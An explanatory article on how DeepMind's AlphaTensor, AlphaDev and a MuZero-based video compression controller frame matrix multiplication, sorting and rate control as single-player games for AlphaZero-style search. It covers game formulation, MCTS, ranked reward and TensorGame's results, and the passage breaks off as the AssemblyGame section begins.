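# Matrix multiplication, sorting and video compression as games for AlphaZero-style search

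## What does it take to turn an engineering problem into a game?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Its best-known results come from board games. In 2017 DeepMind, a London AI laboratory in the Google group, presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. In 2022 and 2023 DeepMind researchers published three systems that apply the method of AlphaZero, or of its successor MuZero, to engineering. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller trained to decide how coarsely to compress each frame of a video. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*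 (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduces AlphaTensor, which looks for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which assembles short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time.

To turn matrix multiplication, sorting and video compression into games, people had to decide what counts as a position, a move, a good result and the end of play, because these problems don't come with a board, an opponent or a winner. The resulting description of a problem as a game is called its formulation.

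AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and the video controller also bear on a dispute over whether to call such programs tools or agents. A tool returns a result or performs a set function for people, whereas an agent chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A program that searches for good plans seems to be both, because it picks long sequences of moves to get a good score but also gives people an answer they asked for. These three systems sharpen the disagreement because each combines a powerful search with a game whose rules and limits people wrote. All three teams use the word "agent", but in reinforcement learning it covers any program that selects actions.

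### The parts of a game

A single-player game is a sequence of choices by one player, scored by fixed rules. Its usual mathematical form is the Markov decision process, which Mandhane and colleagues write as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions available in them. The transition function P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R gives the reward for each step. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count; at γ = 1 they count in full. Because P depends only on the current state and action, the state must contain everything that affects the rest of the game. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards, and the player tries to maximize the expected return.

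Suppose an engineer has a machine with two instructions, "add one" and "double", and wants the shortest program that turns 1 into 10.

| Part | What the designer fixes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the player sees | The current number and the count of moves so far |
| Action | What the player may do | Add one, or double if the result is at most 10 |
| Transition rule | What follows from an action | The number changes accordingly; the count rises by one |
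| Reward | The score for a step | −1 for each move |
| End condition | When play stops | The number is 10, or the player has made six moves; in that case a penalty equal to the distance still missing |

The best game runs 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 and has a return of −4. A player who doubles whenever the rules allow goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 10 and gets −5. Doubling 4 to 8 brings the number closer to 10 but makes the game one move longer, which a player can notice only by looking ahead.

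The penalty in the last row keeps failure from scoring as well as a correct but inefficient program. A player who only adds one stands at 7 after six moves and receives −6 − 3 = −9, the score they would have received by continuing to add one until they reached 10. Without the penalty, they would receive −6, the same as the correct program 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10. Fawzi and colleagues put a similar penalty into AlphaTensor's game so that a player never gains by running out the move limit on purpose.

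Small changes to the formulation change the answer. If doubling carries a penalty of 3 instead of 1, perhaps because it uses more power, the best program becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, with a total penalty of 7 against 8 for the earlier winner. If the machine can also triple, the three-move program 1, 3, 9, 10 becomes possible, which no search of the two-instruction game could have found. Both effects occur in the real systems. To find fast algorithms for a particular chip, Fawzi and colleagues kept AlphaTensor's game and added measured running time to its reward. They also concede that AlphaTensor may miss efficient algorithms because it builds its moves from a fixed list of numbers.

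Such a game also needs an evaluator, the program that checks and scores what the player produces. Here it only makes one comparison with the number 10. In engineering, the evaluator is often the hard part, because it must be right every time and fast enough to run over an enormous number of games.

### How AlphaZero plays and learns

One can solve the example by listing every game. This is hopeless for chess and for AlphaTensor, whose player chooses among more than a trillion moves in most steps of interest. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero instead uses a neural network to guide the search and uses the search to train the network.

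The network takes a state s and returns a list of move probabilities **p** and a single number v. Each probability expresses how promising a move looks before any search, and v estimates the final result from s. Papers often describe these as the outputs of separate policy and value networks, but in AlphaZero one network produces both.

Before each move AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a way of looking ahead that simulates many continuations and spends more simulations on those that look good. During training it runs 800 simulations per move. Each starts at the current state and walks down a tree of states already examined. At every state along the way it picks the move with the highest score under a rule that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give in this form (with N(s) as shorthand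 for a sum):

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) × [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

- Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after taking move a in state s.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave to the move.
- N(s, a) counts the simulations that have taken the move from s, and N(s) counts those that have taken any move from s.
- c₁ and c₂ are constants, 1.25 and 19,652, which set how strongly the network's opinion weighs against the values found so far.

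The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that have a high probability under the network but few visits in the search. It shrinks as N(s, a) grows, so further visits depend increasingly on the move's value. The logarithm has little effect in a search of this size, adding about 0.04 to c₁ after 800 visits.

In the number game, take the state 4 and an undertrained network that gives doubling a probability of 0.7 and adding 0.3. Suppose the first four simulations all double and their results average 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling now scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/5 × 1.25 = 0.65. Adding has no value yet because no simulation has tried it, but it scores 0.3 × 2/1 × 1.25 = 0.75, so the fifth simulation adds. If that simulation returns a value of 0.7, adding scores about 1.12 against 0.69 for doubling, and the search shifts to adding. The network's inaccurate probabilities delayed the better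 move by only a few simulations.

When a simulation reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds the state and uses the network to compute **p** and v for it. It then carries v back up the path, updating Q and N for each move. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel out because Q averages many such estimates, whereas the search in conventional chess programs passes the largest error up to the top of the tree.

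After the last simulation, the visit counts at the current state give a new set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero draws its actual move from π, searches again from the new position, and continues to the end of the game, which has a result z of −1, 0 or +1. Each position then becomes a training example. The network's parameters θ shift so as to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

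whose first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result and whose second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the visit counts (the third keeps the parameters small). The visit counts make a good target because they contain what the network believed before the search together with the corrections that 800 simulations made to it. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets, and so on. Some random noise in the probabilities at the root keeps the search from ignoring moves that the network dislikes.

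In chess, this cycle ran for nine hours and 44 million games. It used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games and 64 to train the network. The trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaZero's "rules only" starting point includes a perfect simulator of the game, an encoding of moves and positions that suits the board, and a limit on the length of games, all of which people provided. Only the learning procedure is general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. An engineering team that adopts AlphaZero therefore has to supply its own game and train its own network.

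### Planning when the rules are missing

AlphaZero's search uses the true rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero, developed by Schrittwieser and colleagues, replaces the rules in all three roles during search with a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts what follows a move.

MuZero first encodes its observations, such as the most recent frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, the dynamics model predicts the reward and the next hidden state. Another network then computes move probabilities and a value from that state, as in AlphaZero. The search is almost the same as AlphaZero's, except that it doesn't filter out illegal moves below the root, because the network soon learns not to propose moves that never occur in real games. It can also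 continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same value.

Training compares the model's predictions with what happened over five successive steps of recorded play. It compares only rewards, values and move probabilities, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real one, and the model can drop any detail that doesn't affect the choice of moves.

MuZero also handles games that score each step, whereas AlphaZero was built for two-player games with a single final result. If a simulation in the number game moves from 4 to 5, scoring −1, and the network estimates a remaining return of −1 from there, the move's value in that simulation is −1 − 1 = −2. Such totals have no natural bounds, so before applying the selection rule, MuZero rescales them to between 0 and 1 using the smallest and largest values found so far in the current search.

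MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without using the rules in its search. On 57 Atari video games, it set new records for both mean and median score. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator, even when searches ran a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the gains from search levelled off at about 100 simulations, which the researchers suggest may be because the learned model was less accurate.

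That loss of certainty is worth accepting when nobody can write the rules down in usable form, or when the rules take too long to run. Video compression meets the first condition and arguably the second. Mandhane and colleagues describe the video encoder as a black box without an explicit equation, in which the treatment of one frame affects the frames after it. The controller also runs 200 simulations for every frame, and without a learned model each would require a trial encoding. AlphaDev is an intermediate case because it plans with the true effects of processor instructions but uses a network to predict a routine's speed, which is slow to measure. Mankowitz and colleagues report that they needed real measurements for fewer than 0.002% of the programs generated. AlphaTensor doesn't need a learned model, since its transition rule is a subtraction, which is fast and exact.

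Even MuZero uses its learned model in place of the rules only during search. It then plays the chosen moves in the real environment, which returns the score. People still choose the available actions and define the score.

### Playing without an opponent

Self-play gives AlphaZero an opponent of exactly its own strength at every stage. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ranked Reward* why this matters. If the opponent is too weak or too strong, the player wins or loses whatever it does, so the result doesn't show which moves were good. A result against an equal opponent is informative, and in self-play the opponent gets stronger as the player improves.

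A single-player game has only the raw score, which may be a poor training signal. The researchers tested their method on bin packing, the problem of fitting a set of boxes into the smallest possible container. They scored a packing by comparing its container with an ideal cube (or square) of the same total volume (or area) as the boxes, so that 1 is perfect. In their two-dimensional puzzles with ten items, the best imperfect packing scored 0.96, so training on raw scores only weakly favors a perfect packing over that one.

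Their remedy, ranked reward, makes the player compete with its own recent scores. The algorithm keeps the last 250 scores and uses a chosen percentile, say the 75th, as a threshold. A new game counts as a win (+1) if it beats the threshold and a loss (−1) if it falls short. A tie is decided at random, unless the score is already perfect. If ties always counted as wins, the player could keep winning without improving. In the number game, if the 75th percentile of recent returns is −5, a return of −4 wins and −6 loses. Once most games reach −4, that becomes the threshold and −5 becomes a loss. A higher percentile acts like a stronger opponent. The player wins about half its games at the 50th percentile and about a quarter at the 75th.

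The gain varied with the puzzles' dimension and size. Without any search at play time, networks trained with the 50th percentile averaged 0.902 on three-dimensional puzzles with ten items, against 0.807 for networks trained on raw scores. At fifty items the averages were 0.838 and 0.762. In two dimensions the advantage was 0.953 to 0.938 at ten items, and there was none at fifty. Networks trained with the 75th percentile learned fastest but did worse than those trained on raw scores in the two-dimensional tests. All the puzzles were made by cutting up a square or a cube, so a perfect packing always existed, and the team tested only bin packing.

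Laterre and colleagues also identify a weakness in ranked reward. Two chess players face the same position, but two bin-packing puzzles may differ in difficulty, so a good performance on a hard puzzle can rank below a poor one on an easy puzzle. Their own puzzles were similar enough that this mattered little. Videos vary more, so Mandhane and colleagues, who cite ranked reward as a precursor, keep a separate record of past performance for each video and target size. Fawzi and colleagues gave AlphaTensor another source of useful feedback. Breaking a given tensor (a three-dimensional block of numbers) into few simple pieces is very hard, but adding simple pieces up is trivial, so they generated five million problems by starting from the solutions and trained the network on these alongside its own games.

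## How did AlphaTensor turn matrix multiplication into a game?

Matrix multiplication follows a fixed procedure, so it isn't obvious what a player would have to decide. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix A has the entries a₁ and a₂ in its top row and a₃ and a₄ in its bottom row, and a second matrix B has b₁ to b₄ in the same positions. The method taught in schools gives the entries of their product C = AB as follows.

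- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

The school method takes eight multiplications and four additions for two 2 × 2 matrices, and n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen published an algorithm that needs only seven multiplications in the 2 × 2 case. It multiplies sums and differences of entries instead of single entries, then adds and subtracts the seven results so that the unwanted terms cancel.

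Strassen's algorithm uses 18 additions and subtractions, so it saves no work on two small tables of ordinary numbers. It helps with large matrices because a matrix's entries can themselves be matrices. A programmer can cut a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix into four 512 × 512 blocks, treat them as a₁ to a₄, and multiply them by Strassen's algorithm, cutting each block into four again at the next level. Adding two large blocks takes far less work than multiplying them, and every level replaces eight multiplications with seven. Ten levels take about 282 million multiplications, compared with 1,074 million for the school method. An algorithm that multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications can multiply N × N matrices in a number of steps that grows like N to the power logₙ R. That exponent is 3 for the school method and about 2.81 for Strassen's, so removing one multiplication from a small case can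 reduce the work for every large one.

What is open to choice, then, is which sums to multiply and where to add the results.

### Matrix multiplication as a tensor

The four formulas above can be written as a 4 × 4 × 4 block of cells. Cell (i, j, k) contains 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ is one of the terms in cₖ, and 0 otherwise. For example, c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, so cells (1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1) contain a 1. In total, eight of the 64 cells contain a 1. This block is the matrix multiplication tensor T₂. For n × n matrices, the tensor is called Tₙ and has n² cells along each side. The tensor is the same whatever numbers A and B contain.

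A rank-one tensor is the simplest kind of block. Three lists of numbers, u, v and w, determine all its cells: the cell at (i, j, k) contains u(i) × v(j) × w(k). Suppose that somebody has written T₂ as the sum of R such pieces, with lists uᵣ, vᵣ and wᵣ for piece number r. Then, for any A and B,

cₖ = Σᵢⱼ T₂(i, j, k) aᵢbⱼ = Σᵣ wᵣ(k) × [Σᵢ uᵣ(i) aᵢ] × [Σⱼ vᵣ(j) bⱼ].

The left-hand equality is the definition of the tensor, and the right-hand one replaces the tensor with the R pieces and regroups the terms. Each piece corresponds to one multiplication. The list u gives the weights for a sum of entries of A, v does the same for B, and w gives the weight of the product of the two sums in each cₖ. The weights are small fixed numbers such as 1, −1 or 2, so applying them doesn't count as a multiplication. Writing the tensor as a sum of R pieces therefore gives an algorithm with R multiplications, and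 the smallest R that works is the rank of the tensor.

In this formula the entries of A always come before the entries of B, so the algorithm still works when the entries are blocks, for which ab and ba usually differ. Shmuel Winograd found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, but Fawzi and colleagues point out that it relies on ab = ba, so it can't be applied recursively to larger matrices.

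Winograd proved that seven multiplications are the minimum for 2 × 2 matrices. For 3 × 3 matrices, the best known algorithm uses 23, and the minimum is still unknown. Finding the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard, and no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Before AlphaTensor, researchers had looked for low-rank decompositions by hand, by numerical optimization and by computer search, usually with shortcuts based on human guesses about what a good algorithm looks like.

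### The rules of TensorGame

Fawzi and colleagues named their game TensorGame. Its state is a tensor, which at the start is the one to take apart: S₀ = Tₙ. On each move the player writes down three lists, and the game subtracts the corresponding piece:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − uₜ ⊗ vₜ ⊗ wₜ,

where ⊗ builds the piece from its lists. In terms of the matrices, as Julian Schrittwieser (2022) explains in *Discovering Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with AlphaTensor*, the player picks which entries of A and B to combine and which entries of C receive the result.

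Each move has a reward of −1. The game ends when every cell of the state is zero, or after 125 moves, the number the school method needs for 5 × 5 matrices, the largest size AlphaTensor played. A player who reaches the limit receives a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the rank of the remaining tensor. The game computes this bound by cutting the tensor into flat slices and adding up their ranks, which are easy to find because each slice is a two-dimensional table. That many more moves would always be enough to finish, so the penalty works like the one in the number game.

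The designers also restricted the numbers in the lists u, v and w to a fixed set, called F. In ordinary arithmetic, F contains −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

Strassen's algorithm is a good first example of a game. Its opening move sets u = v = w = (1, 0, 0, 1), which stands for the product (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), added to c₁ and c₄. The piece has eight non-zero cells, but only two of them, for a₁b₁ in c₁ and a₄b₄ in c₄, coincide with a 1 in T₂. The subtraction clears those two cells but puts −1 into six cells that contained 0, so the number of non-zero cells rises from 8 to 12. The table below shows the whole game. Its last column gives the penalty the player would receive if the game reached the move limit at that point, taking one slice of the tensor for each entry of C.

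| Move | Product | Added to | Subtracted from | Non-zero cells left | Penalty if play stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | c₁, c₄ | | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | c₃ | c₄ | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | a₁(b₂ − b₄) | c₂, c₄ | | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | a₄(b₃ − b₁) | c₁, c₃ | | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | c₂ | c₁ | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | c₄ | | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | c₁ | | 0 | 0 |

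The school method clears one cell per move, so after five moves its player has three cells left. Strassen's player has eight left at that point, as many as at the start, but finishes in two more moves, for a return of −7. The school method's player needs three more, for a return of −8.

Reordering Strassen's moves doesn't help, because any of the seven, played first, raises the number of non-zero cells to 10 or 12. The only opening moves that lower it are the eight moves of the school method, because any piece with more than one non-zero cell covers at least as many zeros of T₂ as ones. A player who judged positions by counting non-zero cells would therefore play the school method and never find Strassen's. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* compares this to a Rubik's Cube, where one sometimes has to scramble a finished face to solve the whole. TensorGame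 doesn't reward a state for having few non-zero cells, so the network has to learn which tensors with many non-zero cells are close to the end of the game.

When the state reaches zero, the subtracted pieces add up exactly to the starting tensor, so the formula above gives the right product for every pair of matrices. Anyone can check this without testing the algorithm on examples or trusting the network that found it. The check only repeats the subtractions, in whole numbers and so without rounding, over at most 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 cells. Each result is only an upper bound on the rank, because a shorter game may exist. A finished game also doesn't guarantee small rounding errors when a computer runs the algorithm on numbers with a limited number of digits. On one standard measure of error, where lower is better, Strassen's algorithm applied twice scores 144, and the 49-multiplication algorithms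 that AlphaTensor found for 4 × 4 matrices range from 136 to 1,046.

### Coping with 10³³ moves

A move in the n × n game consists of three lists of n² numbers, each from F, so there are at most |F|^(3n²) moves. With five permitted values, this is about 244 million for 2 × 2 matrices, 7 × 10¹⁸ for 3 × 3 and 4 × 10³³ for 4 × 4. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) report in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* that their largest figure is 30 orders of magnitude above the figure for Go. The number of different moves is somewhat smaller, because reversing the signs of two of the lists leaves the piece unchanged.

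AlphaZero gives every legal move a probability, but AlphaTensor has too many moves for that, so it follows Sampled AlphaZero, an extension designed for this case. Whenever the search adds a state to its tree, the network generates 32 candidate moves, each part by part, as a language model generates text. The search uses the candidates' frequencies as the probabilities P in AlphaZero's selection rule, so a move that comes up 8 times in 32 gets 0.25. It considers only these candidates, so it cannot choose a good move that the network never proposes at that state. With 800 simulations per move (200 early in training), the search is no larger than AlphaZero's, so its success depends mostly on how good the network's proposals are. The search saves some work by keeping a table of tensors already reached. Subtractions can come in any order, so many sequences lead to the same state, and the table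 merges them.

The network learns to propose moves partly from the five million synthetic examples, which the researchers made by generating the solutions first. For each one, a program picks a number of pieces from 1 to 125 and fills their lists at random, with zeros in four places out of five and 1 or −1 in nearly all the rest. These examples make up 90% of the training data in the first 10,000 steps. After that, AlphaTensor's own games supply 70%, the examples 25%, and a store of its best games 5%. Random tensors have different properties from the matrix multiplication tensors, but training on both the examples and the games worked much better than training on either alone.

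A change of basis restates the task in terms of mixtures of the original entries, such as a₁ + a₃ in place of a₁. This changes the tensor but not its rank, and any algorithm found in the new basis can be translated back to the original basis. The researchers generated 100,000 random changes of basis and had AlphaTensor play in all of them in parallel, so it needed to succeed in only one.

Changing the basis also loosens the limit that F imposes. An algorithm whose lists stay between −2 and 2 in one basis may contain other numbers after translation, and the 4 × 4 algorithms that AlphaTensor found do contain −3 and −4. But the team allowed only changes of basis that turn whole numbers into whole numbers, so any algorithm that needs a half or an imaginary number stays out of reach. They did this because whole numbers keep the check exact, and because an algorithm written in whole numbers works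 in every kind of arithmetic, including those that have no halves. For future work, the team proposed having AlphaTensor search for F itself.

AlphaTensor also exploits the problem's symmetries in several smaller ways. Before each query to the network, it shuffles the tensor's rows, columns and layers and flips some signs. It then undoes these changes in the network's output. The network's architecture already ignores the order of rows and columns. AlphaTensor makes an extra training example from each finished game by swapping a random move with the last one, which is valid because the order of moves doesn't matter.

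AlphaTensor also evaluates states differently from AlphaZero, which estimates the average result. AlphaTensor's network predicts a whole distribution of returns, and the search uses only the average of the top quarter. Suppose that one move always leads to a return of −50, while another leads to −55 three times in four and −47 otherwise. The second move has a worse average, −53, but a better top quarter, −47. This optimism would lose games in chess, but TensorGame has no randomness and no opponent, and one excellent game is enough because the algorithm it produces can be reused indefinitely.

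To find out how much each component matters, Fawzi and colleagues repeated the search for 4 × 4 algorithms in ordinary arithmetic, leaving out one component each time.

| Version of AlphaTensor | Multiplications for 4 × 4 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 49 |
| Without the distribution of returns as they modelled it | 52 |
| Without retraining on the best games | 52 |
| Without sign flips and shuffles | 53 |
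| Without changes of basis | 58 |
| Without its own games (synthetic examples only) | 60 |
| Without synthetic examples | 64 |

Without the synthetic examples, the system did no better than the school method, which also takes 64 multiplications. The complete system only matched a result from 1969 in this test, since Strassen's algorithm applied twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. The comparison gives one figure per version and no spread across repeated runs, so the differences between 49, 52 and 53 are weaker evidence than the large ones.

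### What the training produced

A single network learned all the matrix sizes together. Each game began with a randomly chosen product of an n × m and an m × p matrix, with n, m and p up to 5, and the program padded smaller tensors with zeros to 25 × 25 × 25 cells. Training took about a week. The network trained for 600,000 steps of 2,048 positions each on 64 cores of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs, chips built for neural networks), while 1,600 other programs played the games.

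For all 20 sizes, the system matched or lowered the best known number of multiplications. It lowered the number for three sizes in ordinary arithmetic and for five in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

| Size | School method | Best known before | AlphaTensor, modulo 2 | AlphaTensor, ordinary arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
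| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 64 | 49 | 47 | 49 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 80 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 125 | 98 | 96 | 98 |

The 4 × 4 result attracted the most attention, as nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 multiplications in over 50 years. Applied level by level, the new algorithm has an exponent of about 2.778, against Strassen's 2.807. But it is valid only modulo 2, where subtracting is the same as adding and more terms cancel. The team tried to carry it over to ordinary arithmetic by giving each 1 in its lists a plus or minus sign. A SAT solver, a program that either solves a logical puzzle or proves that it has no solution, proved that no choice of signs works. The same held for the 5 × 5 algorithm with 96 multiplications. Other algorithms with these counts might still exist in ordinary arithmetic.

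This record depended on training one network on every size. Modulo 2, that network found the algorithm with 47 multiplications, whereas one trained only on 4 × 4 matrices stopped at 49. The researchers traced the improvement to two smaller problems, 3 × 3 by 3 × 4 and 3 × 4 by 4 × 4. A new network reached 47 very quickly when it started with the solutions to both, but not when it started with the solutions to only one.

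The three records in ordinary arithmetic improve on earlier algorithms for their own sizes but don't beat Strassen's algorithm for very large matrices. An algorithm that multiplies n × m and m × p matrices with R multiplications has an exponent of 3 log R / log(nmp). The 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 algorithm uses 76 multiplications, which gives 2.82, slightly worse than Strassen's 2.81. It would need 74 or fewer to do better. Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT, who shares the record for the lowest theoretical exponent, told Quanta Magazine that the result seemed "a little overhyped" and called AlphaTensor "another tool". Other researchers have since lowered some of the multiplication counts. One of these improvements came within days, from a conventional search that started with AlphaTensor's 5 × 5 algorithm.

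The records for small matrices also carry over to larger sizes, though more modestly. For example, Strassen's method splits the product of a 5 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 10 matrix into four products of size 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 and three of size 2 × 4 by 4 × 5. Each of the three smaller products takes 33 multiplications. AlphaTensor reduced the count for each of the four larger ones from 48 to 47, which lowers the total from 291 to 287. The team used an ordinary search program, without the game, to try all such combinations, including some with AlphaTensor's own algorithms in place of Strassen's at the top level. This improved the best known count for more than 70 sizes up to 12 × 12.

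AlphaTensor set no record for 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, but it found 14,235 algorithms with 49 multiplications, none of which can be turned into another by a symmetry of the problem. Until then, researchers knew of only one kind, Strassen's algorithm applied twice. The variety interests mathematicians, and it also lets people choose among algorithms that use the same number of multiplications.

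### Changing the game

The player is separate from the game, so the researchers could pose other problems by changing the rules. They replaced the starting tensor with the one for multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix (in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal) by a list of n numbers. AlphaTensor solved the cases n = 3 to 6. The researchers noticed a pattern in its solutions, extended it to every n and proved that it works. Their algorithm uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, or 54 for n = 10, while earlier algorithms use roughly n².

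In another problem, which used a form of arithmetic with 17 numbers, the largest case had about 10²⁹ possible moves. The team split each move into three, so that the player wrote u, then v, then w. This made games three times as long but reduced each decision to 17⁸, or about seven billion, options. AlphaTensor then rediscovered the Fourier transform, a technique that gives the optimal answer to this problem. DeepMind researchers have since adapted TensorGame to quantum circuits under the name AlphaTensor-Quantum.

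The change with the most practical purpose was to add measured running time to the reward. The number of multiplications is only a proxy for speed, because running time on a real chip also depends on how the hardware moves data and on how the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, groups the operations. In this experiment, Fawzi and colleagues set AlphaTensor the task of multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each cut into 16 blocks, on either an Nvidia V100 graphics processor (GPU) or Google's second-generation TPU. AlphaTensor chose only how to combine the blocks, and standard software multiplied the blocks themselves.

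After each successful game, a server with the target chip compiled the new algorithm and timed it against Strassen's algorithm applied twice. The extra reward, paid only at the end of a successful game, was

5 × (Strassen's time / new algorithm's time − 0.8).

An algorithm as fast as Strassen's earned 5 × 0.2 = 1 point, and one that ran 10% faster earned 1.5, so a 10% gain in speed counted as much as saving half a multiplication. The designers added this reward only late in training, when AlphaTensor had already found algorithms with few multiplications. They kept the penalty of 1 per move throughout because it steers training towards efficient algorithms.

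When the team timed one algorithm repeatedly by normal programming practice, its speed advantage over Strassen's algorithm ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mostly because the GPU changes its clock speed while it works. They reduced the noise by timing Strassen's algorithm immediately after the new one, taking the ratio, and using the median of four such ratios. They timed the most promising algorithms on more machines, up to 17 for those in the top 5%. Timing was far too slow to repeat inside the search, so an additional part of the network learned to predict the times.

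The timings excluded moving data to the chip's memory, cutting the matrices into blocks and reassembling the result. The researchers argued that users usually perform many multiplications in a row, which spreads the transfer time across them, and that carefully written code can make the cutting take almost no time. They also relied on an automatic compiler and acknowledged that hand-written code would often run faster. The table gives the speed-ups they measured over standard matrix multiplication with the algorithms trained for size 8,192.

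| Matrix size | GPU, Strassen twice | GPU, AlphaTensor | TPU, Strassen twice | TPU, AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| 16,384 | 13.8% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 20,480 | 21.3% | 23.9% | 8.4% | 13.9% |

DeepMind's announcement described these algorithms as 10–20% faster than the commonly used ones, which is a fair summary of most of the measurements against standard multiplication. However, Strassen's algorithm already provided much of that gain, and AlphaTensor's lead over it was between 2.6 and 5.5 percentage points across all the sizes tested.

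The algorithms that run faster than Strassen's use the same 49 multiplications and more additions. They are faster because the compiler can merge their additions and multiplications into fewer combined operations. The researchers gave AlphaTensor no information about this merging, so it could find algorithms that exploit it only by using the timings.

An algorithm found this way is tailored to the hardware used to score it. When the team ran each algorithm on the other chip, the speed-ups fell to 2.8% and 4.4%. Matrix size also mattered. For matrices of size 16,384 on the TPU, an algorithm trained for that size gave a 13.5% speed-up, compared with 11.2% for the one trained at 8,192.

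## How did AlphaDev turn sorting into a game?

A finished game of TensorGame always gives a correct algorithm, but a finished sorting program may fail on even one input, or sort every input correctly but run slowly. AlphaDev therefore needed a score that covers both correctness and speed, and a set of tests strong enough to show that a program never fails.

### Short sorts inside long ones

AlphaDev's main results concern lists of three, four and five numbers. Such short lists matter because programs sort long lists by splitting them into shorter ones. For example, the sort function in libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project, picks one item, the pivot, moves smaller items to one side and larger items to the other, and then sorts each side the same way.

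LLVM's source code uses the short sorts at two points in this process. When a part has exactly three, four or five items, a short sort finishes it. The three-item routine also helps to choose pivots by sorting the first, middle and last items of a part, and the middle value becomes the pivot. In a part with more than 128 items, the code sorts three groups of three and then sorts the three middle values, so each split takes four calls. Sorting a million numbers can therefore call the three-item routine many thousands of times. The routines for four and five items run less often. Parts of 6 to 23 items go to insertion sort, which slots each item into place among the ones before it, so a four-item sort runs only when a part has exactly four items.

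### Instructions, registers and sorting networks

AlphaDev builds its programs from assembly instructions, the elementary operations that a processor carries out. The processor works on values in its registers, a few very fast storage slots, and copies data between them and the much larger main memory. A short sort needs only a few kinds of instruction:

- A move (mov) copies a value from one place to another.
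- A comparison (cmp) sets a flag that records whether one value is less than, equal to or greater than another.
- A conditional move (cmov) copies a value only if the flag has a particular setting, such as "less than".
- A jump makes the program continue at a different point, usually depending on the flag. Programmers call this branching.

The best human-made programs for three, four and five items are sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the values in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A network for three positions A, B and C compares B with C, then A with C, then A with B. With the input 9, 7, 2, the comparators give 9, 2, 7, then 7, 2, 9, then 2, 7, 9. The comparisons are the same for every input, so the program doesn't need to branch. This saves time because processors predict which way a branch will go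 and have to redo work when the prediction is wrong, which happens often with numbers in random order.

In assembly, a comparator takes four instructions. A move copies one value, a comparison sets the flag, and two conditional moves leave the smaller value in one register and the larger in another. The three-item network therefore needs 12 instructions for its comparators, three to load the items from memory and three to store them, for a total of 18. The same arithmetic gives 28 instructions for four items, with five comparators, and 46 for five items, with nine. AlphaDev had to beat these human benchmarks.

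### The rules of AssemblyGame

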